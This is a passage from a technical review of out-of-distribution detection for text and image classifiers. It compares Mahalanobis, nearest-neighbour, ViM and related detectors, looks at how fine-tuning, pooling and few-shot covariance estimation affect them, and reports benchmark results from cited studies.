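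Sun and colleagues justify this with a statistical test that rejected normality for the embeddings of each class. With thousands of embeddings per class, such a test also rejects normality when the departure from it is small and harmless, so the detection results are better evidence. On CIFAR-10, using the same trained network, the nearest-neighbour detector averaged an AUROC of 94.6%, compared with 86.5% for Mahalanobis and 90.9% for MSP.

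On ImageNet with ordinary training, the nearest-neighbour detector averaged 84.4%, MSP 82.0% and Mahalanobis 55.5%. The nearest-neighbour detector averaged higher than MSP because of its results on textures, where it scored 97.4% and MSP scored 79.6%. MSP was ahead on the other three OOD collections. Contrastive training, which pulls embeddings of the same class together, raised the nearest-neighbour average to 90.9%.

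The method still assumes that OOD inputs land in sparsely populated regions, and the theoretical argument for it treats them as equally likely anywhere outside the dense ID region. An unsupported request worded like a supported one is a clear exception, because it can land inside the dense region.

Without the scaling step, the share of OOD images that pass when 95% of ID images pass rose by 61 percentage points on ImageNet.

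The setting $k$ also has to suit the amount of data. Sun and colleagues used 50 for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for ImageNet. When they kept only 1% of the ImageNet training images, the best value fell to 10. CLINC150 has 100 training requests per intent. With only five per intent, the 50 nearest neighbors would always include examples from other intents, even for an ordinary request. Speed is less of a concern. *ReMaD* (2026) notes that comparing each input with individual stored samples can take a lot of computation for large datasets, but most text classification datasets are small by that standard.

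### ViM: the part of the embedding outside the training subspace

ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, combines the embedding with the logits. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, describe these steps:

1. Shift the origin of the embedding space so that the classifier's last layer needs no bias term.
2. Find the $D$ directions in which the training embeddings extend furthest from this origin. These span the principal subspace.
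3. Remove from a new embedding the part inside that subspace, leaving a residual $r(x)$.
4. Multiply the length of the residual by a constant $\alpha$, and add the result to the logits as an extra "none of these" class.

The constant is the average top logit on the training data divided by the average residual length, which puts the new logit on the same scale as the others. The OOD score is the softmax probability of the extra class:

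$$p_0(x) = \frac{e^{\alpha\lVert r(x)\rVert}}{e^{\alpha\lVert r(x)\rVert} + \sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Ranking inputs by the extra class's probability gives the same order as ranking them by $\alpha\lVert r(x)\rVert + E(x)$, where $E(x)$ is the energy at $T = 1$. For example, two inputs that both have logits (4, 1, 0) have the same MSP and energy. If their scaled residuals $\alpha\lVert r(x)\rVert$ are 4 and 8, the extra class gets a probability of 0.48 for the first and 0.98 for the second.

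ViM assumes that training embeddings lie close to a flat subspace and that OOD embeddings lie further outside it. On ImageNet, with the convolutional network BiT, it averaged an AUROC of 90.9% over four OOD collections, ahead of Mahalanobis (86.6%) and energy (78.5%). But it ranked third on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, which had the shortest residuals (the parts of the embeddings outside the subspace) of the four. The residual adds little when the embedding of an unfamiliar input lies inside the training subspace.

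Wang and colleagues also tested a vision transformer pretrained on a larger image collection and fine-tuned on ImageNet. ViM averaged 96.2% on it, Mahalanobis 96.0% and MSP 89.4%. This setup is much closer to a modern text classifier than a network trained from scratch is, so a good Mahalanobis result on text may owe more to pretraining than to anything particular to language. But pretraining and architecture do not fully determine how well Mahalanobis works. Wang and colleagues and Sun and colleagues both tested it on the same transformer architecture, with the threshold set to accept 95% of ID images. It accepted 25% of the texture images in the first experiment and 71% in the second, although the texture sets were nearly the same.

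### Mahalanobis distance on requests to an assistant

In *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021) tested the method on three intent datasets. CLINC150 provided 15,000 training requests, 4,500 supported test requests and 1,000 unsupported ones. ROSTD has about 30,000 training requests in 12 classes, and they also tested a version with the classes merged into three. Its OOD texts are mostly subjective, vague or emotional remarks. SNIPS has only seven intents and no OOD texts, so they held out randomly chosen intents as OOD, kept about 75% of the data as ID, and averaged the results over the splits.

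They trained each encoder on the ID intents, tuned it for intent classification alone, and scored the same classifiers with both MSP and Mahalanobis distance. The convolutional network (CNN) started from pretrained GloVe word vectors. The table gives the mean AUROC in percent over ten runs, with the reported spread.

| Dataset | CNN, MSP | CNN, Mahalanobis | RoBERTa, MSP | RoBERTa, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
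| CLINC150 | 94.1 ± 0.6 | 95.2 ± 0.2 | 97.1 ± 0.6 | 98.4 ± 0.1 |
| ROSTD, 12 classes | 95.2 ± 1.2 | 98.1 ± 0.2 | 99.3 ± 0.2 | 99.8 ± 0.1 |
| ROSTD, 3 classes | 97.0 ± 0.8 | 99.0 ± 0.2 | 99.2 ± 0.5 | 99.8 ± 0.1 |
| SNIPS | 93.7 ± 2.3 | 87.1 ± 9.4 | 95.3 ± 2.8 | 97.6 ± 1.9 |

With RoBERTa, Mahalanobis performed best on every dataset. Its gain on CLINC150 looks small in AUROC but is larger at a strict threshold. When the threshold accepts 95% of supported requests, MSP also accepts 12.5% of unsupported ones, and Mahalanobis 7.3%. In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) found a similar order on CLINC150 with a fine-tuned BERT, with an AUROC of 97.9% for Mahalanobis and 97.0% for MSP.

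On CLINC150, changing the encoder helped more than changing the detector. Replacing the CNN with RoBERTa while keeping MSP added 3.0 points, and then replacing MSP with Mahalanobis added another 1.3.

How much Mahalanobis helped also depended on the encoder. On SNIPS, the CNN did worse with Mahalanobis (87.1%) than with MSP (93.7%), though the spread of 9.4 points makes the size of that loss uncertain. On CLINC150, Mahalanobis raised the CNN's AUROC but let through a larger share of unsupported requests at the 95% threshold (27.8%, up from 24.4%).

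### Why fine-tuned RoBERTa suits the method

Podolskiy and colleagues attribute the difference to how the embeddings are arranged. In fine-tuned RoBERTa, the class means on CLINC150 are almost at right angles, with an average cosine similarity of 0, against 0.35 for the CNN. The class means are also all about the same distance from the origin (19.75 ± 0.23), and the embeddings of individual requests point in nearly the same direction as their class mean.

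Tight clusters around 150 means occupy roughly 150 of the embedding's dimensions, leaving most of the space nearly empty of ID data. One can rewrite the Mahalanobis distance to show why this helps:

$$d(x) = \min_c \sum_i \frac{y_i^2}{\lambda_i}$$

Here $y_i$ is the deviation from the class mean along the $i$-th principal direction of the data, and $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the ID data along it. When $\lambda_i$ is tiny, even a small deviation adds a lot to the distance. For fine-tuned RoBERTa, Podolskiy and colleagues found that unsupported requests had larger terms beyond the 150th direction, while supported ones did not. They found no such clear pattern for the CNN, or for RoBERTa before fine-tuning. Euclidean distance gives low-variance directions no extra weight, and it did far worse than every version of Mahalanobis distance they tried.

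Fine-tuned RoBERTa's class means have nearly equal lengths, which may also help the Mahalanobis detector. On many image models, the detector performs poorly until embeddings are scaled to the same length. This is only a partial explanation, because the RoBERTa figures cover class means and not OOD embeddings.

This explanation does not account for every success or failure of the method. Ren and colleagues did a similar decomposition for a CIFAR-100 classifier with CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, and found the useful signal in the 120 directions with the largest variance. The remaining directions looked alike for both datasets and obscured it. They proposed relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data and so cancels directions that do not distinguish the classes. It raised AUROC from 74.9% to 81.0% on that pair, but on CLINC150 with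 fine-tuned BERT it was slightly worse than the original distance (97.6% against 97.9%).

Some of the remaining errors on text came from wrong labels. In CLINC150, "give me the weather forecast for today" is labelled OOD even though the dataset has a weather intent. Mislabelled requests like this caused the largest errors, and they limit what can be concluded from a near-perfect AUROC. If 1% of the OOD test requests were really supported and scored like other supported requests, a flawless detector would get an AUROC of about 99.5%.

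Other errors were real mistakes by the detector. It accepted "read my friend's text message", though CLINC150 has an intent only for sending text messages, not for reading them. On SNIPS, results dropped sharply when a random split kept one of two related intents for training and held out the other, as with searching for film screenings and searching for creative works. Much of the spread in the SNIPS row therefore comes from which intents were held out. Podolskiy and colleagues say the method has most difficulty with semantically similar requests, and they warn that overfitting the classifier could spoil the geometry the method relies on. All three of their datasets consist of short requests, so the results are little evidence of how the method performs on long documents.

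### Too few texts to estimate a covariance

New assistants often start with a handful of examples per intent. Five examples for each of 150 intents make 750 texts. Subtracting the class means uses one degree of freedom per class, so the shared covariance $\Sigma$ has rank at most 150 × (5 − 1) = 600. *DEFTS* (2026), a method for few-shot image classification, uses the same count for its covariance estimate. RoBERTa-base embeddings have 768 dimensions, so at least 168 directions have an estimated variance of zero, and $\Sigma$ has no inverse.

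The usual workaround is a pseudo-inverse, which *Igeood* (2022) also describes for image networks. It gives zero weight to directions with zero estimated variance. This is especially harmful on fine-tuned RoBERTa, because unsupported requests show up in directions where the ID data barely vary. Those directions would count heavily with plenty of data, but many of them get zero weight when there is too little.

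Earlier evidence on small training sets was mixed. Lee and colleagues reported that their full method stayed accurate on CIFAR-10 with fewer training images. Tajwar and colleagues used only the last layer, and found that Mahalanobis beat MSP on 14 of 16 image pairs with full training sets but on only 7 with a tenth of the data. They attributed the decline to the covariance estimate. On CIFAR, a tenth of the data is still 5,000 images for about 512 dimensions, so a non-invertible covariance matrix cannot be the cause, though a noisy estimate could be. The classifiers were also trained on less data.

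Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023), in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, separated the effect of fine-tuning the encoder on few examples from that of estimating the covariance on few examples. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on five ROSTD requests per class, 60 in all, and changed only the number of requests used to estimate the covariance. AUROC was 85.0% with the same 60 requests and 98.9% with all 30,000 or so, close to the 99.8% that Podolskiy and colleagues got from full training. The lower score was therefore due mainly to the covariance estimate. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 requests.

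Someone with only 60 texts cannot use 30,000, so Talur and colleagues replaced the covariance estimate instead. Their main correction, shrinkage, mixes it with a multiple of the identity matrix $I$:

$$\Sigma_{\text{shrunk}} = (1-\alpha)\,\Sigma + \alpha\,\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)}{d}\,I$$

Here $d$ is the number of dimensions, $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)/d$ is the average variance, and $\alpha$ is a mixing weight unrelated to ViM's constant. They fixed $\alpha$ at 0.1. Suppose the estimated variances in two directions are 4 and 0. The average is 2, so shrinkage changes them to 3.8 and 0.2. A deviation of 1 in the second direction then adds 1/0.2 = 5 to the squared distance, whereas with the pseudo-inverse it would add nothing.

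They repeated each experiment 20 times with newly drawn training texts. The table gives mean AUROCs in percent with five examples per class.

| Dataset | Training texts | Mahalanobis, standard | Mahalanobis, shrinkage | Energy | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD, 3 classes | 15 | 71.4 | 94.9 | 93.4 | 93.0 |
| SNIPS, 5 classes | 25 | 76.6 | 90.2 | 88.9 | 89.3 |
| ROSTD, 12 classes | 60 | 85.1 | 94.4 | 93.9 | 92.1 |
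| CLINC150, 150 classes | 750 | 94.3 | 94.8 | 95.0 | 94.1 |

The standard version did worst where there were the fewest training texts in total, as expected from the rank argument. Shrinkage added 23.6 points on the three-class version of ROSTD and 0.5 on CLINC150. With ten examples per intent, CLINC150 has 1,500 training texts, more than the number of dimensions, and the gain disappeared (96.1% with and without shrinkage). Two other corrections did about as well at five examples per class: the Ledoit–Wolf estimator, which computes the mixing weight from the data, and the Van Ness estimator, which keeps the variances and sets every covariance to zero.

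Shrinkage fixes a serious fault in the Mahalanobis detector, but the corrected detector is only slightly better than simpler scores. At five examples per class, it beat MSP by 0.8 to 2.3 points, but results varied by about 3 points between runs on every dataset except CLINC150. On CLINC150, the energy score did as well, and it needs no covariance estimate. Talur and colleagues also tested only intent datasets and one encoder.

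They did not test the other two distance detectors, which behave differently when texts are scarce. Nearest-neighbour distance needs no covariance estimate, but $k$ has to be very small. ViM can fail if $D$ is too large. Wang and colleagues used $D = 512$ for 768-dimensional embeddings, but 60 training embeddings span at most 60 dimensions, so every training residual would be zero, as would the denominator of $\alpha$. A much smaller $D$ would avoid this but would treat some ordinary variation as unfamiliar.

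*OpenAutoNLU* (Arshinov, Boriskin and colleagues, 2026) describes a text classification library that generally restricts Mahalanobis distance to larger datasets. It pairs full fine-tuning with marginal Mahalanobis distance, which uses one mean for all the data instead of one per class. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) found that this version performed almost as well as the original on images. The library chooses full fine-tuning only when every class has more than 80 examples, and for most smaller datasets it uses a few-shot classifier with MSP. That cutoff is safe for 150 intents but can be too low for three, because 81 examples per class make only 243 texts, too few for the covariance matrix of a 768-dimensional embedding to have an inverse.

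## How the text is represented before distance is measured

Changing a distance detector's embedding can matter more than changing its distance measure. In *Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Chen, Bi and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on the film-review sentences of SST-2 and used Mahalanobis distance to detect newsgroup posts. The AUROC was 90.48% with the usual embedding and 99.99% with a different embedding from the same network.

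Researchers working on images have seldom had to choose a representation. A typical convolutional network averages over the positions in a picture, and most detectors use the resulting vector. But Lee and colleagues combined several layers in 2018, and *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) argues that the intermediate layers of image models contain complementary signals, especially in CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. With text, researchers have to decide which tokens and layers to use, and whether to fine-tune the encoder first.

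FPR95 below is the share of OOD texts that pass when 95% of ID texts pass, unless stated otherwise.

### Which tokens and which layers

RoBERTa-base puts a marker token at the start of every text and passes all the tokens through 12 layers, each of which gives every token a new vector. Let $h_i^j$ be the vector of token $j$ in layer $i$, with $n$ tokens and $L$ layers. Three ways of getting one embedding from these vectors are:

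- **First token:** $h_L^1$, the marker's vector in the last layer. The classification head reads this vector during fine-tuning, which is why most detectors use it.
- **Last-layer average:** $\frac{1}{n}\sum_j h_L^j$, the mean over all tokens in the last layer.
- **All-layer average:** $\frac{1}{Ln}\sum_i\sum_j h_i^j$, the mean over all tokens in every layer.

Each representation has 768 numbers, so the Mahalanobis formula applies unchanged. Chen, Bi and colleagues compared these and two other combinations on the same fine-tuned classifiers. The last column of the table averages over four in-distribution datasets (SST-2, IMDB, 20 Newsgroups and the question collection TREC-10), each tested against several datasets from other tasks.

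| Tokens | Layers | SST-2 against 20 Newsgroups, AUROC (%) | Four ID datasets, mean FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | last | 90.48 | 17.42 |
| Average | last | 93.17 | 14.82 |
| First | all | 94.34 | 13.26 |
| Average | first and last | 98.65 | not reported |
| Average | all | 99.99 | 3.12 |

MSP had a mean FPR95 of 41.63% on these classifiers. Switching from MSP to Mahalanobis distance lowered it by about 24 points, and switching the embedding lowered it by another 14.

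Averaging over tokens and averaging over layers each helped a little, but doing both helped far more. One likely reason is that the first token is the same marker in every text, so its vector in the early layers contains little information about the words that follow, and adding those layers helps little unless the other tokens are included too. A test by Chen, Bi and colleagues fits this explanation. They used a probe, a small classifier that tries to predict some property of a text from its embedding, to identify which words a sentence contained. Accuracy fell from 10.8% to 5.6% when they averaged the first token over all layers, and rose to 17.4% when they averaged every token over all layers.

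The same probes suggest that detection improved because the all-layer average captures sentence length better. Accuracy at predicting length rose from 48.6% with the usual embedding to 91.3% with the all-layer average, the largest rise of the ten properties tested. SST-2 sentences are short and newsgroup posts are long, so an embedding that captures length makes the posts easy to detect.

Averaging embeddings across all layers greatly improves detection of text from another source but makes almost no difference for detecting an unfamiliar class. With SST-2 as ID, it raised AUROC from 69.9% to 97.6% when the OOD data were full-length IMDB reviews, and from 75.5% to 82.3% when they were customer reviews. AUROC rose only from 83.4% to 83.8% for held-out news topics, and from 97.6% to 97.9% for the unsupported requests in CLINC150.

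The gain also varied with the encoder. It averaged 4.7 points of AUROC across the four ID datasets for ALBERT but under one point for BERT-base, which did slightly worse than before on TREC-10. Choosing particular layers seems unnecessary. The best combination used seven of the twelve layers and beat the plain average by only 0.3 points, and finding it required a search on the test data, which a real user could not do.

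### Is fine-tuning needed at all?

All of those embeddings came from fine-tuned encoders. In *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) measured Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distances between first-token embeddings from a pretrained RoBERTa-base that they did not fine-tune. They took the means, covariance and neighbours from the training texts.

The tests with 20 Newsgroups as ID used seven OOD collections, including film reviews, image captions, headlines and assistant requests. With Mahalanobis distance, the frozen encoder had an FPR95 of 0% on six of them and 1.2% on the seventh, IMDB. After ordinary fine-tuning for ten epochs (passes through the training data), the same detector's FPR95 was between 8.7% and 28.5%. Differences in length may have helped the frozen encoder here too, because most of the OOD texts are much shorter than newsgroup posts, while IMDB reviews, the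 only ones it did not separate completely, are about as long.

Then they held out some classes of News Category and used the headlines from those classes as OOD data. This time the frozen encoder did worst. The table shows AUROC for Mahalanobis distance before fine-tuning, after one epoch and after ten.

| ID and OOD texts | Frozen | 1 epoch | 10 epochs | Classifier accuracy, 1 and 10 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
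| 20 Newsgroups, RTE | 100.0 | 96.1 | 94.5 | 79.1, 85.8 |
| IMDB, SST-2 | 99.6 | 95.1 | 89.3 | 93.8, 93.9 |
| News Category, held-out classes | 55.0 | 82.9 | 88.7 | 74.5, 89.0 |

A frozen encoder puts a whole dataset into one tight cluster. In frozen RoBERTa, the class means of 20 Newsgroups were only 1.5° apart on average, while a typical post was 4.3° from its own class mean. Posts on different topics are therefore mixed together, but a caption or a film review falls outside the cluster. A headline from a held-out class falls inside the cluster of in-distribution headlines because it comes from the same source. One epoch of fine-tuning moved the class means to about 90° apart, which splits the single cluster into many with gaps between them. Texts from an unseen class tend to land in these gaps. Texts from other datasets can land there too, closer to some in-distribution class than they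 were before fine-tuning.

Uppaal and colleagues recommend stopping fine-tuning early as a compromise. This works well for IMDB, where nine more epochs raised accuracy by 0.1 points and lowered AUROC by almost six. On 20 Newsgroups, stopping early lowers accuracy by nearly seven points, and on News Category it worsens both accuracy and detection. Training only a classification head on the frozen encoder does not solve the problem either, since it reached 61% accuracy on 20 Newsgroups after 100 epochs, compared with 86% after ten epochs of full fine-tuning.

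The choice of distance also matters on the hardest of the three tests, the held-out headlines. With the frozen encoder, nearest-neighbour distance scored 81.6%, compared with 55.0% for Mahalanobis distance. After ten epochs, nearest-neighbour distance scored 92.4%.

### Whether the kind of shift explains the disagreement

Earlier work on unseen intents had relied on fine-tuning. Podolskiy and colleagues, for example, found that unsupported requests stood out in RoBERTa's low-variance directions only after fine-tuning. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of fine-tuning in *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*, using four pairs of datasets dominated by background shift and four dominated by semantic shift. Two of the background-shift pairs use toxicity detection, pairing tweets with Jigsaw comments from Wikipedia.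 The results suggest that fine-tuning helps detect some kinds of OOD text and makes others harder to detect.

The table gives FPR95 in percent for Mahalanobis distance on RoBERTa-base. The last column is a score that combines the two encoders.

| Shift | ID texts | OOD texts | Frozen | Fine-tuned | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | SST-2 | IMDB | 0.0 | 91.3 | 0.0 |
| Background | IMDB | SST-2 | 1.5 | 47.8 | 8.2 |
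| Background | Tweets | Jigsaw | 44.4 | 88.5 | 53.4 |
| Background | Jigsaw | Tweets | 73.7 | 96.3 | 85.9 |
| Semantic | News Category | held-out classes | 90.1 | 58.2 | 64.8 |
| Semantic | AG News | held-out classes | 87.6 | 64.1 | 63.3 |
| Semantic | ROSTD | unsupported requests | 31.3 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Semantic | CLINC150 | unsupported requests | 73.3 | 12.3 | 14.9 |

Fine-tuning made detection worse in all four background-shift rows and better in all four semantic-shift rows. Nearest-neighbour distance gave nearly the same averages, so the pattern does not come from the Mahalanobis formula. But detection was "near perfect" only for the film reviews. With frozen RoBERTa, the detector missed 44% and 74% of the OOD texts in the two toxicity pairs, although both are background shifts.

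Chen, Yang and colleagues attribute the damage to the information that fine-tuning discards. While fine-tuning RoBERTa on SST-2, they probed the embedding for sentence length and for whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. Accuracy on both probes fell during training, as did the AUROC for detecting IMDB. Sentence length isn't useful for classifying sentiment, but it separates IMDB from SST-2 very well.

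The two declines could occur together without one causing the other, so they also tried training methods meant to preserve the pretrained features. The most effective method trained the classification head first and then the whole network. It lowered the average FPR95 under background shift from 81.0% to 60.3%, which supports the causal explanation, though this was still about twice the frozen encoder's 29.9%. Under semantic shift, the same method raised FPR95 from 33.9% to 41.6%.

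Together, the two studies led by Chen suggest that fine-tuning removes information about length and style mainly from the last-layer first token. The all-layer average from an encoder fine-tuned on SST-2 still detected IMDB with an AUROC of 97.6%, so much of that information must remain elsewhere in the network.

GNOME, the combined score in the table, uses both the fine-tuned encoder and a frozen copy. It computes the Mahalanobis distance in each encoder, subtracts the average distance of ID validation texts, divides by the standard deviation of those distances, and averages the two results. A text that is six standard deviations above average in the frozen encoder and exactly average in the fine-tuned one gets a combined distance of 3, still well above a typical ID text. GNOME averaged an FPR95 of 36.5% over the eight pairs, against 50.3% for the frozen encoder and 57.4% for the fine-tuned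 one. Combining five fine-tuned encoders only lowered it to 55.4%, so the benefit comes from combining different representations rather than averaging more models. GNOME requires a second pass through an encoder for every text.

The frozen results also depend on the choice of encoder and pooling, not only on the kind of shift. Under background shift, FPR95 was 58.7% for frozen RoBERTa-large and 60.6% for frozen BERT-base, about twice the figure for RoBERTa-base. When Chen, Yang and colleagues averaged the frozen token embeddings over the first and last layers, FPR95 fell from 70.7% to 47.5% under semantic shift but rose from 29.9% to 36.0% under background shift. Uppaal and colleagues had found that averaging the last layer made almost no difference, but they compared the two embeddings only on pairs where both already scored close to 100%.

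The clearest exceptions come from a small study of BERT-base, *Detecting out-of-distribution text using topological features of transformer-based language models* (Pollano, Chaudhuri and Simmons, 2023), which used HuffPost stories on politics and entertainment as ID. With frozen first-token embeddings and Mahalanobis distance, the AUROC for IMDB reviews was only 79.9%. Many reviews had embeddings close to those of entertainment stories about films, so the large difference in style did little to separate them. Fine-tuning improved AUROC slightly, to 81.4%, but worsened FPR95, the share of reviews let through, from 70.4% to 85.2%.

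Fine-tuning also improved detection of articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, from 89.7% to 94.9%, even though these come from a different source. Their subject matter explains this better than their source does, since they include stories about dust storms and car crashes, which belong to neither ID topic. For HuffPost's business stories, where only the topic changes, AUROC rose from 63.8% to 88.5%.

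Pollano and colleagues also tried features that describe the shape of BERT's attention maps, the tables of weights for how strongly each token draws on the others. These features detected IMDB with an AUROC of 94.0%, but business stories with only 54.3%, and fine-tuning barely changed either result. The features seem to capture sentence structure but not topic.

Whether to fine-tune should depend on whether the classification task uses the features that set the OOD texts apart. Fine-tuning tends to strengthen those features if the task uses them and to erase them if it doesn't, at least from the embedding that most detectors use. Combining layers does not make up for missing class labels when the OOD texts belong to an unseen class. In a comparison in *Multi-Level Knowledge Distillation for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Text* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), a method that combined embeddings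 from several layers without class labels had an AUROC of 96.8% with the film-review dataset SST as ID, but 77.5% on CLINC150.

### Learning which tokens to weight

AP-OOD, from Hofmann and colleagues, learns how much weight to give each token instead of averaging them equally. It starts from the squared Mahalanobis distance as a sum over directions:

$$d^2(\bar z, \mu) = \sum_j \left(w_j^\top \bar z - w_j^\top \mu\right)^2$$

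Here $\bar z$ is the average of the text's token vectors, $\mu$ is the average over the training data, and the directions $w_j$ come from the inverse covariance matrix. AP-OOD keeps the sum but learns the directions, and uses each one to pool the tokens as well:

1. For direction $w_j$, take its dot product with every token vector $z_s$ in the text.
2. Turn the results into weights with a softmax, $a_s = e^{\beta w_j^\top z_s} / \sum_t e^{\beta w_j^\top z_t}$.
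3. Form the weighted average of the tokens and project it onto $w_j$.
4. Do the same for all the tokens in the training texts at once, which gives a reference value.
5. Square the difference between the two values and add up the squares over all directions.

The constant $\beta$ controls how strongly the weighting favors some tokens over others. At $\beta = 0$, every token has the same weight, and if the number of directions equals the embedding dimension, the method reduces to Mahalanobis distance.

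The two-token example that defeats averaging, with ID tokens at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and OOD tokens at (−1, 1) and (1, −1), shows what the weights do. Take a single direction $w = (1, 1)$ with $\beta = 1$. The ID tokens have dot products of 2 and −2, so their weights are 0.982 and 0.018, the pooled vector is about (0.96, 0.96), and its projection is 1.93. Both OOD tokens have a dot product of 0, so they get equal weights and the projection is 0. The reference value from the training texts is also 1.93. The squared distance is therefore 0 for an ID text and about 3.7 for an OOD text. (In their own version of this example, Hofmann and colleagues replaced the dot product with a distance, which works better in two dimensions.)

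Training adjusts the directions $w_j$ to reduce the average distance of the ID texts. This alone would shrink every $w_j$ to zero, so the loss also includes the term $-\sum_j \log \lVert w_j \rVert^2$, which grows sharply as a direction shrinks toward zero. The language model stays frozen, and the method can use OOD texts but does not need them.

The main test used PEGASUS, a summarization model, fine-tuned on BBC articles from XSUM. The detectors used the token vectors of the input article. Deep SVDD, the strongest baseline, trains a small network to map in-distribution inputs close to a single point.

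| Detector | CNN/Daily Mail, FPR95 | Newsroom, FPR95 | Reddit, FPR95 | Samsum dialogues, FPR95 | Mean FPR95 | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 99.4 | 88.5 | 51.3 | 3.1 | 60.6 | 80.4 |
| Mahalanobis | 92.2 | 64.0 | 2.4 | 0.2 | 39.7 | 88.4 |
| Deep SVDD | 74.2 | 36.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 27.8 | 91.6 |
| AP-OOD | 12.9 | 5.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.7 | 98.9 |

All the figures are percentages. Most of AP-OOD's gain came from the two news collections, which resemble the BBC articles most closely. The older methods already did well on casual dialogues, and all of them except nearest neighbour did well on Reddit posts.

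Mahalanobis distance beat nearest-neighbour distance by eight points of AUROC here, but nearest neighbour did better when the detectors used the vectors of the generated summary, scoring 88.5% against 86.0%. AP-OOD's advantage was much smaller on English-to-French translation, where its mean FPR95 was 70.4%, compared with 77.1% for the best earlier method.

These are summarisation and translation models, not classifiers. They have no classes, so the Mahalanobis baseline uses a single mean for all the training texts. No classification loss has pushed the token vectors into class clusters or removed information the classes do not need. AP-OOD may still help with a fine-tuned text classifier, since pooling loses information there too, but these experiments do not test it. The only classifier Hofmann and colleagues report on sorted recordings of machines. With unfamiliar machines as OOD, AP-OOD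 had an FPR95 of 22.4%, compared with 36.4% for MSP.

### Classifiers built on large language models

A text classifier today may run on a model a hundred or more times the size of RoBERTa-base, which has about 110 million parameters. In *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023) tested LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, using the last token's vector as the embedding. In these models, each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's vector reflects the whole text.

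They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model to write the name of the correct class after each text. To save computation, they used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additional matrices. In the tests that used other datasets as OOD, the ID datasets were SST-2 and 20 Newsgroups. To test on unseen intents, they took the banking and travel requests from CLINC150, kept half the intents in each group as ID and held out the rest as OOD. The figures are AUROCs in percent for Mahalanobis distance.

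| ID texts | OOD texts | Frozen, 7B | Frozen, 65B | Fine-tuned, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | other datasets | 99.1 | 99.1 | 99.3 |
| 20 Newsgroups | other datasets | 99.7 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| Banking intents | held-out intents | 89.6 | 95.1 | 95.8 |
| Travel intents | held-out intents | 89.5 | 95.9 | 98.0 |

Fine-tuning still matters for unseen intents. On travel requests, it cut the 7B model's FPR95 from 68.0% to 4.5%. Scale partly substituted for fine-tuning. The frozen 65B model came close to the fine-tuned 7B model in AUROC, though it still let through 18.2% of the unseen travel requests. These models are several generations old, so a frozen model today may do better.

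Unlike in the RoBERTa results, fine-tuning did not noticeably harm the detection of other datasets. The training objective may explain the difference. When Liu, Zhan and colleagues replaced the model's language output with a classification head and fine-tuned that on SST-2, every detector did worse than when they trained the model to write the class name, and the distance detectors declined most. Fine-tuning can therefore still harm detection in a classifier built on a large language model if it is trained with a classification head, as RoBERTa was.

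Fine-tuning mattered even more for MSP. In this setup, MSP uses the probability of the first token of each class name, and the frozen model has not been trained to answer with those names. On 20 Newsgroups, MSP's AUROC was 44.1% with the frozen 7B model and 95.9% after fine-tuning.

Liu, Zhan and colleagues recommend cosine distance, which measures the angle between a text's embedding and similar ID embeddings. With plenty of data it was about as good as Mahalanobis distance, and with little data it was much better. At five examples per banking intent, cosine distance scored 96.2% and Mahalanobis 86.3%. At one example per class, Mahalanobis scored exactly 50% on every dataset, because a single example is its own class mean, which leaves no deviations from which to estimate the covariance.

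They attribute the success of cosine distance to the shape of the embedding space. Pairs of CLINC150 requests had an average cosine similarity of 0.47 in LLaMA-7B and 0.999 in RoBERTa-large, so nearly all of RoBERTa-large's embeddings point the same way. This can't be the whole explanation, because frozen RoBERTa-large also reached 99.8% with cosine distance on 20 Newsgroups in their own comparison. Embeddings this similar therefore don't prevent good detection when the OOD texts come from another dataset, but they may be more of a problem for unseen intents. On the banking requests, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large scored 82.1% with Mahalanobis distance and fine-tuned LLaMA-7B scored 95.8%, although the two models also differ in size, pretraining data and training objective.

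Compressing the model can also make detection worse. Storing the frozen 7B model's weights as 8-bit integers lowered the Mahalanobis AUROC on SST-2 from 99.1% to 95.5%, so anyone who compresses a classifier to save memory should retest the detector.

The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) still relies mainly on these LLaMA experiments for evidence of how fine-tuning affects detection in large language models. The newer methods it lists mostly use other signals, such as the matrices that LoRA adds or the ratio between the likelihoods that a fine-tuned model and its pretrained original assign to a text. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) develops the likelihood-ratio method, which uses both versions of the model, as GNOME does.

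Frozen embeddings are still used for a related task, filtering harmful prompts. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) modelled about 40,000 safe prompts with three frozen text encoders and flagged prompts that did not resemble them. On OffensEval, a collection of offensive posts, their detector wrongly flagged 2.0% of safe prompts when it caught 95% of the offensive texts, compared with 75.2% for the best of the baselines, which included specialised safety models. They chose frozen encoders partly because of what they call the "fine-tuning paradox", in which a task needs fine-tuning but fine-tuning damages the geometry that detection relies on.

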